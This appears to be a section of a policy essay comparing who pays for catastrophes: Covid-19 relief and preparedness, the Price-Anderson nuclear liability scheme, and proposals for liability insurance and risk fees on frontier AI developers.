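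A government that had collected this premium would have known each firm's payroll, revenue and bank account before the pandemic. It could then have paid quickly and in proportion to losses, which the United States could not do in April 2020. It could also have charged less to firms with cash reserves or a workable plan for operating during an outbreak. However, targeting does not require a premium. Canada's wage subsidy, introduced during the pandemic, at first went only to firms whose revenue had fallen by 30%.

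Politicians would probably not have kept to the terms of a prearranged scheme. Congress made PPP loans easier to forgive in June 2020, after most firms had already borrowed. In January 2021 it let firms deduct expenses paid with the loans, a change worth about $100 billion. A prearranged scheme would have faced the same pressure to pay more than promised, and to rescue firms that had never joined. Its main benefit would probably have been better targeting rather than more careful behavior by firms.

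Governments can also charge for a rescue afterwards. Early in the pandemic, the economist Gernot Wagner, in *The Leadership Failure That Will Cost Us Everything*, called government an "insurer and investor of last resort" and opposed corporate bailouts that gave the public no shares in return. Germany did roughly what he wanted with the airline Lufthansa. As part of a larger rescue in 2020, it bought 20% of the company for about €300 million, and by September 2022 it had sold the shares for more than €1 billion. Taking shares works for an airline but not for a small business such as a hairdresser, and it gives a firm no reason to prepare for a catastrophe unless its owners expect such terms.

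### Buying vaccines before they worked

In May 2020 the US government started Operation Warp Speed, which paid for vaccine trials, factories and doses at the same time instead of one after another. Its budget reached about $18 billion by the end of the year. The table shows the first large order from each supplier.

| Supplier | Doses | Price | First American authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 100 million | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
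| Moderna | 100 million | $1.5 billion | December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | 100 million | $1 billion | February 2021 |
| Novavax | 100 million | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca | 300 million | up to $1.2 billion | none |
| Sanofi and GSK | 100 million | up to $2.1 billion | none |

More than half of the money in the US government's orders for six Covid-19 vaccines was for ones that Americans could not get until 2022, or at all. A company that had staked everything on one of those would have been in serious trouble. The government could back all six and needed only one or two to succeed.

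A firm acting alone would usually build too little capacity or build it too late. Suppose a factory for 100 million courses of vaccine costs $1 billion and is useless if the vaccine fails, and the chance of failure is four in five. A firm that waits for the trial results spends the $1 billion only if the vaccine works, so building early costs an extra $0.8 billion on average. To break even, a firm that builds early would have to earn an extra $4 billion, or $40 a course, in the one case in five where the vaccine works. Covid-19 vaccines sold for about $6 to $40 a course, and a firm that waited could have made most of those sales a few months later.

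The public gains much more from an early start. If getting the vaccine a few months sooner is worth $500 a course in health and income, the factory's expected benefit is $10 billion. The firm cannot collect most of this, partly because governments and public opinion hold prices down, and partly because vaccination also helps people who never buy a dose. A monopolist would face the same problem, so careless rivals are not the cause.

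Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply*, estimated that capacity for 3 billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or $5,800 per course of yearly capacity. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $576 to $989 per course, because it would have completed widespread vaccination more than four months sooner. These estimates depend on assumptions about how fast economies recover after vaccination, but even a tenth of the estimated value per course would exceed the price of most vaccines.

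A companion paper, *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja et al., 2021), advised governments to pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk that a vaccine fails. A promise to buy successful doses is weaker because a firm can fill the order without hurrying. Warp Speed used both methods. Pfizer took no federal money for development and expanded its factories at its own risk, so some early capacity would have existed without the programme. But Pfizer had a guaranteed buyer, and it still halved its production target for 2020.

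Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from Covid-19 worldwide in their first year. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million by late 2024. Even the lower estimate would make the vaccine orders a very good purchase. Britain also ordered several vaccines early, and its public inquiry called the result "an extraordinary feat", according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*.

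Rich countries bought mainly for themselves. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

### Stockpiles, tests and plans

The British inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett has published the most detailed official account of how a government prepared for the pandemic. Its *Module 1* report (Hallett, 2024) found that the country was "ill prepared" for any catastrophic emergency, although many people in 2019 thought it one of the best prepared in the world. An international index that year ranked Britain second for health security, behind the United States. British planners had concentrated on influenza, and hospitals were running close to capacity even in normal times. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that more than 235,000 people in Britain had died with Covid-19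 by the end of 2023, and that the Inquiry thought better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and costs.

British scientists had a reliable test in January 2020, but the country lacked the coordinated laboratory capacity to use it widely. By March officials had halted most testing outside hospitals, and they then had little data on how fast the virus was spreading. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reports these findings from the Inquiry's seventh report, published in November 2026, which also criticised the lack of financial support for people told to isolate. The government eventually gave its testing and tracing programmes a total budget of £37 billion (GCN Chambers' *Module 7 hears asymptomatic spread of Covid not taken seriously enough* (2025)).

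Delay also led to more deaths. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published modelling which suggested that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. *Inquiry Module Reports* notes that the head of the statistics regulator later wrote to the Inquiry about how it had presented its modelling.

Among Britain's failures, buying protective equipment was the worst value for money. The stockpile was too small and poorly managed, and suppliers were concentrated in China. Officials spent about £15 billion on masks, gowns and other protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026). They also set up a "High Priority Lane" that tended to favour suppliers with government connections. Fraud was a small part of the loss, an estimated £256 million (McKeon, 2026, *£10bn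 wasted amid scramble for covid PPE procurement, UK inquiry finds*).

Much of the waste came from buying in a panic. The National Audit Office, which audits British public spending, calculated that the equipment bought between February and July 2020 cost £12.5 billion and would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. Even so, a full stockpile would not clearly have saved money. If the equipment lasted five years, replacing it would cost £500 million a year, while the expected saving would be £100 million a year with a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, or £400 million with a 4% chance. The case for a full stockpile therefore depends on the lives it would protect. A smaller stock that hospitals use and refill, with factories ready to make more, would be much cheaper.

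The American stockpile had the same weakness. Officials gave out about 85 million of its N95 respirators, masks that filter fine particles, during the influenza pandemic of 2009 and never fully replaced them. In early 2020 it held about 42 million masks of all kinds, around 1% of what the health department thought a severe pandemic might require in a year. In 2022 GAO put the department's leadership of emergencies on its list of high-risk government activities. The Republican-led House of Representatives subcommittee on the pandemic praised Warp Speed in its final report of December 2024, but criticised the stockpile and the fraud in relief programmes.

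### Neglect without a rival

Governments knew the general danger of a pandemic. Britain's official risk register listed pandemic influenza among the gravest threats to the country. A British exercise in 2016 found that existing plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. An American exercise in 2019, which simulated a new influenza from China, exposed shortages and confusion over who was in charge. Ignorance explains some mistakes, such as planning for influenza rather than a coronavirus, but not why officials left known gaps open.

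The Manhattan Institute's *Pandemic Preparedness* offers a budgetary explanation. Congress expects American agencies to justify their spending with measurable improvements, and preparing for a pandemic produces none until one happens. The paper adds that officials had no published estimate of the odds of a pandemic to support their case, and no bonds or other securities from which to infer one. That claim overstates the lack of information, since Metabiota had modeled pandemic risk and the World Bank had issued pandemic bonds.

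A government that spent too much on masks would not have lost its citizens to a rival government. Competition for customers therefore cannot have caused governments to neglect pandemic preparedness, though preparedness had to compete for money with more visible spending, and voters seldom reward it. This weakens the first step of the two-step argument as a general explanation. If institutions neglect tail risk even without competitors, some of insurers' neglect may have the same causes.

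But competition did matter in the supply of masks. Prestige Ameritech, a manufacturer in Texas, expanded during the 2009 pandemic and hired about 150 people. When the danger passed, hospitals went back to cheaper imports, and the company had to lay off the new staff and nearly went bankrupt. Its co-owner, Mike Bowen, told Congress in May 2020 that he had spent years warning about the reliance on foreign masks. He was not a neutral witness, because he wanted government contracts, but his company is still one of the few clear examples of what the first step of the argument predicts.

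### Places that remembered SARS and MERS

An outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015. The government then changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency. South Korea found its first case of Covid-19 on January 20, 2020, at almost the same time as the United States, and approved a commercial test about two weeks later. By mid-March its laboratories had run more than 250,000 tests. In the United States, a faulty test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had delayed detection for weeks. Taiwan had set up a permanent command centre for epidemics after SARS struck in 2003, and began checking travellers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019.

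| Country | Earlier outbreak | Confirmed Covid-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS, 2003 | about 40 |
| South Korea | MERS, 2015 | about 110 |
| Canada | SARS, 2003 | about 800 |
| Britain | few cases of either | about 2,200 |
| United States | few cases of either | about 2,500 |

The differences are too large to be counting errors, but preparation is only one possible cause. Taiwan is an island, South Korea's only land border is closed, and people in both places were used to wearing masks. New Zealand did about as well as Taiwan in this period without having had a serious SARS outbreak.

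Canada's experience suggests that the lessons of an epidemic can fade within two decades. After SARS killed 44 people there, the government created a national public health agency. In 2019, 16 years after the outbreak, that agency threw away about two million expired masks from one warehouse without replacing them. Hong Kong's experience of SARS did not fully prepare it for Covid-19 either. It kept deaths very low for two years, but many of its oldest residents remained unvaccinated, and thousands of people died within a few months when Covid-19 spread widely in early 2022.

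### Preparedness since 2023

In 2023 the European Union bought something close to an insurance policy when it agreed to pay manufacturers up to €160 million a year to keep factories ready to make 325 million vaccine doses a year. At two doses per course, this costs about €1 a year for each course. Even at a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic, the contract is worthwhile if having the capacity ready when one happens is worth more than about €100 a course. Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues' lowest estimate of that value was more than five times as high, though the factories would still need a vaccine that their equipment could make.

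The United States has cut some of its pandemic preparations. In May 2025 the health department cancelled a contract worth more than $700 million with Moderna for vaccines against influenza strains that could cause a pandemic, including bird flu. In August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said these vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, and the department put money into older vaccine technology instead. Many vaccine researchers rejected his reasoning. Manufacturers can redesign mRNA vaccines faster than most other kinds, so the department is giving up speed, which was the main source of value in the estimates above.

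Britain published a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy in March 2026. Hallett welcomed it as a start but made 11 further recommendations on procurement that July, including better management of the stockpile and more domestic manufacturing. The Inquiry's findings on the economic response, which will cover the furlough scheme, are due in the first half of 2027 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *inquiry sets out 2026 schedule* (2026)).

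Governments have also tried to share the risk between countries. Members of the WHO adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025, but left the hardest part to an annex. Under it, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines and medicines during a pandemic, at least half as a donation. The samples work a little like an insurance premium, and poor countries can provide them more easily than cash.

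Countries cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and what laboratories and databases would have to do (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). They now aim to finish by May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The United States, which has many of the largest vaccine companies, left the WHO in January 2026.

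### Paying without preparing

Covid-19 is strong evidence that only a state could have paid for a loss of this size. American federal relief totaled about $4.6 trillion, almost three times the capital of all the world's property and casualty insurers. Federal debt rose from about 79% of national income to almost 100% in a single year. Yet for most of 2020 the government could borrow for ten years at less than 1% interest, which no insurer could have done after such a loss.

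The central bank bought a large part of the debt, and inflation later reduced its real value, so savers and bondholders bore some of the cost without agreeing to it. Poorer states could not do the same. By the International Monetary Fund's count, extra spending and tax relief came to more than 11% of national income in rich countries by late 2021 but only about 3% in low-income ones. The evidence therefore supports a rich and trusted state as insurer, a narrower claim than the argument's second step.

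The case against the state as insurer rests on what it did before 2020. A good insurer charges for a risk and presses its customers to reduce it. Governments did neither for pandemics, and they had less reason to because they could borrow so easily afterwards. If a pandemic that costs the American government $4.6 trillion has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $46 billion a year, not counting deaths. Spending $10 billion a year on preparedness would pay for itself if it cut that expected cost by 22%. If the yearly chance were 4%, a cut of about 5% would be enough.

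Both readings can be right, because being able to borrow does not make a government careful. Hallett recommended an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness, which could press ministers to close gaps found in exercises. It would resemble an insurer's inspector, but an inspector can recommend refusing cover or charging more, whereas ministers would still control the budget.

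## State cover for nuclear accidents and proposals to extend it to AI

The United States decided who would pay for nuclear accidents in 1957, when its nuclear industry was just starting, whereas governments decided who would pay for Covid-19 after the losses had begun. A government study that year estimated that a reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage, but insurers together offered only $60 million of liability cover. Utilities largely refused to build reactors on those terms. The electricity company in Shavell's example would have built them anyway, because it could lose no more than its assets, but real utilities had profitable businesses to protect.

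Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million. Insurers covered the first $60 million and the government covered the other $500 million. Congress chose a sum that the federal budget could absorb, according to Wood's *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981).

### Who would pay today

The government has since passed most of its share to the industry. Insurers now cover the first $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the rest, up to about $166 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion. The law protects owners from claims above that total. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for the rest, and the law specifies no source of funds.

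The table shows who would pay for accidents of three sizes, in billions of dollars. The first is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which led to the largest payments so far.

| Damage to the public | Insurers | All reactor owners | Left for Congress to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 15.8 | 73.7 |

The owners' layer is a compulsory pool, so no utility can cut its costs by staying out. Each owner would also pay for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to care how they run their plants. After Three Mile Island the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. INPO once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by showing the board warnings that managers had ignored (Trout 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*).

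But the owners pay nothing into this layer until an accident happens. Reitze and Rowe (1987) called the result an illusion of coverage. The law also limits each reactor's payments to $24.7 million a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Some owners might struggle to pay even the yearly amount. Japan shut down all its reactors after the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and a similar shutdown in the United States would cut the owners' income when the payments were due.

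### What the insurers charged

Private insurers seem to have taken the danger more seriously than the government did. According to a 1981 report cited by Trout, insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study had estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

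This seems to be evidence against both steps of the argument, because insurers did not underprice a rare catastrophe and the government was more complacent than they were. However, the report used premiums from 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. By then, American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years with one such accident, so insurers could have reached a similar figure by dividing accidents by reactor-years.

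Earlier prices make a better test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used them to estimate the risk at a licensing hearing for Three Mile Island itself. For the top layer of cover, insurers charged $1,000 a year per $1 million. Denenberg assumed that 42% of this paid for expenses, which left $580 for claims:

$580 / $1,000,000 = about 1 in 1,700

Wood applied the same method to smaller losses. The premiums implied that an accident as costly as Three Mile Island, which had by then cost $25 million in claims, would happen about once in 1,060 reactor-years. The government's Reactor Safety Study implied once in 33,000. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years is about 38% on the insurers' estimate and 1.5% on the government's. A single accident is weak evidence, but it favours the insurers' estimate over the government's by about 25 to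 1.

The insurers may not have thought a large claim was as likely as their premium implied, though. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per $1 million of cover, so part of the premium paid for capital. If half of the $580 did, the implied chance of a large claim falls to about 1 in 3,400, still far above the government's figure.

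Later estimates disagree widely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) circulated a study of actual reactor incidents that estimated 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) replied that this was 30 times too high, partly because utilities had made repairs since the accidents (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1983).

| Source of the estimate | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
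|---|---|---|
| Premiums in 1973 | Large claims from the public | 1 in 1,700 |
| Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| Premiums in 1981 | Large insured loss | 1 in 400 |
| Study of incidents, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 590 to 1 in 220 |
| INPO's reply, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 6,700 |

Trout also writes that a 1992 review proved the insurers' estimate more accurate, which overstates what the review found. The review, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, did not mention insurers. Taylor, a senior official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, found that the risk had fallen since the 1970s and warned that the absolute figures were very uncertain.

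American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. At the insurers' figure of 1 in 400 per reactor-year, there should have been about ten. Either the improvements Taylor described made reactors much safer, or that figure was too high from the start.

Today's premiums look expensive by comparison. A site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If the chance of a full payout were 1 in 4,000, the expected cost of full payouts would be $125,000, about a ninth of the premium. Insurers' margin is smaller than this suggests because they also have to cover expenses and smaller claims, and they have refunded part of the premium when claims were low.

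A lack of competition may explain the caution. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all the nuclear liability insurance in the country, so no careless rival can take its customers. It inspects each plant and adds surcharges that, according to Trout, broadly match the regulator's and INPO's ratings. Insurers can therefore price a rare danger with some care when nobody can undercut them, but this is weak evidence against the first step because they might not do so in a competitive market.

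The pool has also never had to price the worst accidents. Its limit of $500 million per site is a lifetime total, according to American Nuclear Insurers, and the $60 million that insurers offered in 1957 would be worth about $690 million today. After seventy years of experience, private insurers have not taken on a larger share of the tail risk.

The evidence against the second step is stronger. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that when the government sold its own cover to reactor owners, it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate. Running a reactor more safely therefore did not lower the fee.

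### Whether the Act is a subsidy

Critics say that the liability limit spares the industry part of the cost of its worst accidents. The Fukushima accident, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. If the damage were as large, taxpayers or victims would bear more than $42 billion of it. Victims could not have insured themselves against the loss, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

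The size of the subsidy depends on the probability of such an accident, which nobody knows well. In the table's example of a $90 billion accident at a single reactor, $73.7 billion lies above the limit. If the yearly chance of that accident is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is worth about $7.4 million per reactor a year, or less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the subsidy is a tenth as large.

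These figures are based on the assumption that owners would otherwise pay in full. Most could not, since $90 billion exceeds the value of nearly any utility, and a bankrupt owner would leave victims with less than the Act guarantees. Supporters also argue that the scheme gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. But owners with large assets benefit from the limit, and the industry still regards it as a condition for building new reactors. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

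### Proposals for AI

Some researchers want similar rules for companies that develop the most advanced AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. In his first 2024 paper, Trout proposed making developers liable for catastrophic accidents, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and requiring them to insure. One of his reasons is that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, and compulsory premiums would make them pay for the danger in advance.

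The second 2024 paper deals with losses too large for private insurers. Under its proposal, developers would have to buy cover from the government each time they trained a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on the chance of a disaster, which the government would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

A developer has a reason to understate the danger. Trout would therefore exclude a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, and would pay respondents by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. An answer earns more if it is more common than the group predicted. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, provided they expect most of the others to do the same.

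The method can reward experts for honesty, but it cannot supply knowledge they lack, and there are too few actual disasters to check their answers against. Sincere experts could easily differ by a factor of 100 on the chance of a disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, an estimated chance of 1 in 1,000 gives a fee of $1 billion, while 1 in 100,000 gives $10 million.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would add more to projects that several developers support. Under the standard formula, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no extra money, but one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets another $12 million from the government. The formula is meant to overcome each developer's reluctance to pay for research that also helps its rivals.

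By 2025 Trout favoured a narrow insurance mandate. A few leading developers would have to insure against specified catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, and could not use an insurer owned solely by one of them. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could gain from such a mandate, though it did not fund the research.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose objections Trout discusses, doubt that insurers could price an AI company's safety. Cyber insurers have struggled to do this for their customers, and AI changes faster. Premiums would probably depend on crude facts such as a company's size and the industries it serves, so a careful developer might pay as much as a careless one. Trout replies that insurers could refuse cover to companies that skip basic precautions, and that even a crude premium would discourage developers from releasing risky products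 too widely. To refuse cover on those grounds, insurers would have to know which precautions work, and developers employ most of the people who know that.

Insurers already carry some AI risk without charging for it, as they once did with terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of this risk falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. Insurers have begun to exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

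The paper proposes layered cover. Private insurers would sell policies with limits in the billions by 2030, and a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and possibly a government backstop would cover larger losses. Its authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which have a stake in who pays. They warn that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI, so one fault could produce claims from many businesses at once.

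### Where the nuclear precedent breaks down

That concentration would also weaken a pool like the reactor owners'. If five developers had to raise $15 billion after an accident, each would owe $3 billion, compared with $158 million for each of 95 reactors. The accident might reveal a flaw that the developers' models share. Nuclear accidents are easy to identify, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

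Some of the experts Trout cites fear that AI could cause human extinction, a loss that no insurance can cover. Trout concedes in a footnote that governments could not be made to pay damages for it either. A fee could still make developers more careful because they would pay it beforehand, but it would then be a tax on risk rather than an insurance premium.

Setting that tax would be extremely hard. At $9 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $3,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would justify a tax of $3 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance a tax of $3 million. No one could use past losses to tell which probability was closer to the truth. A government that set the tax too low would also never face a claim, whereas a nuclear insurer that charges too little risks losing its own money.
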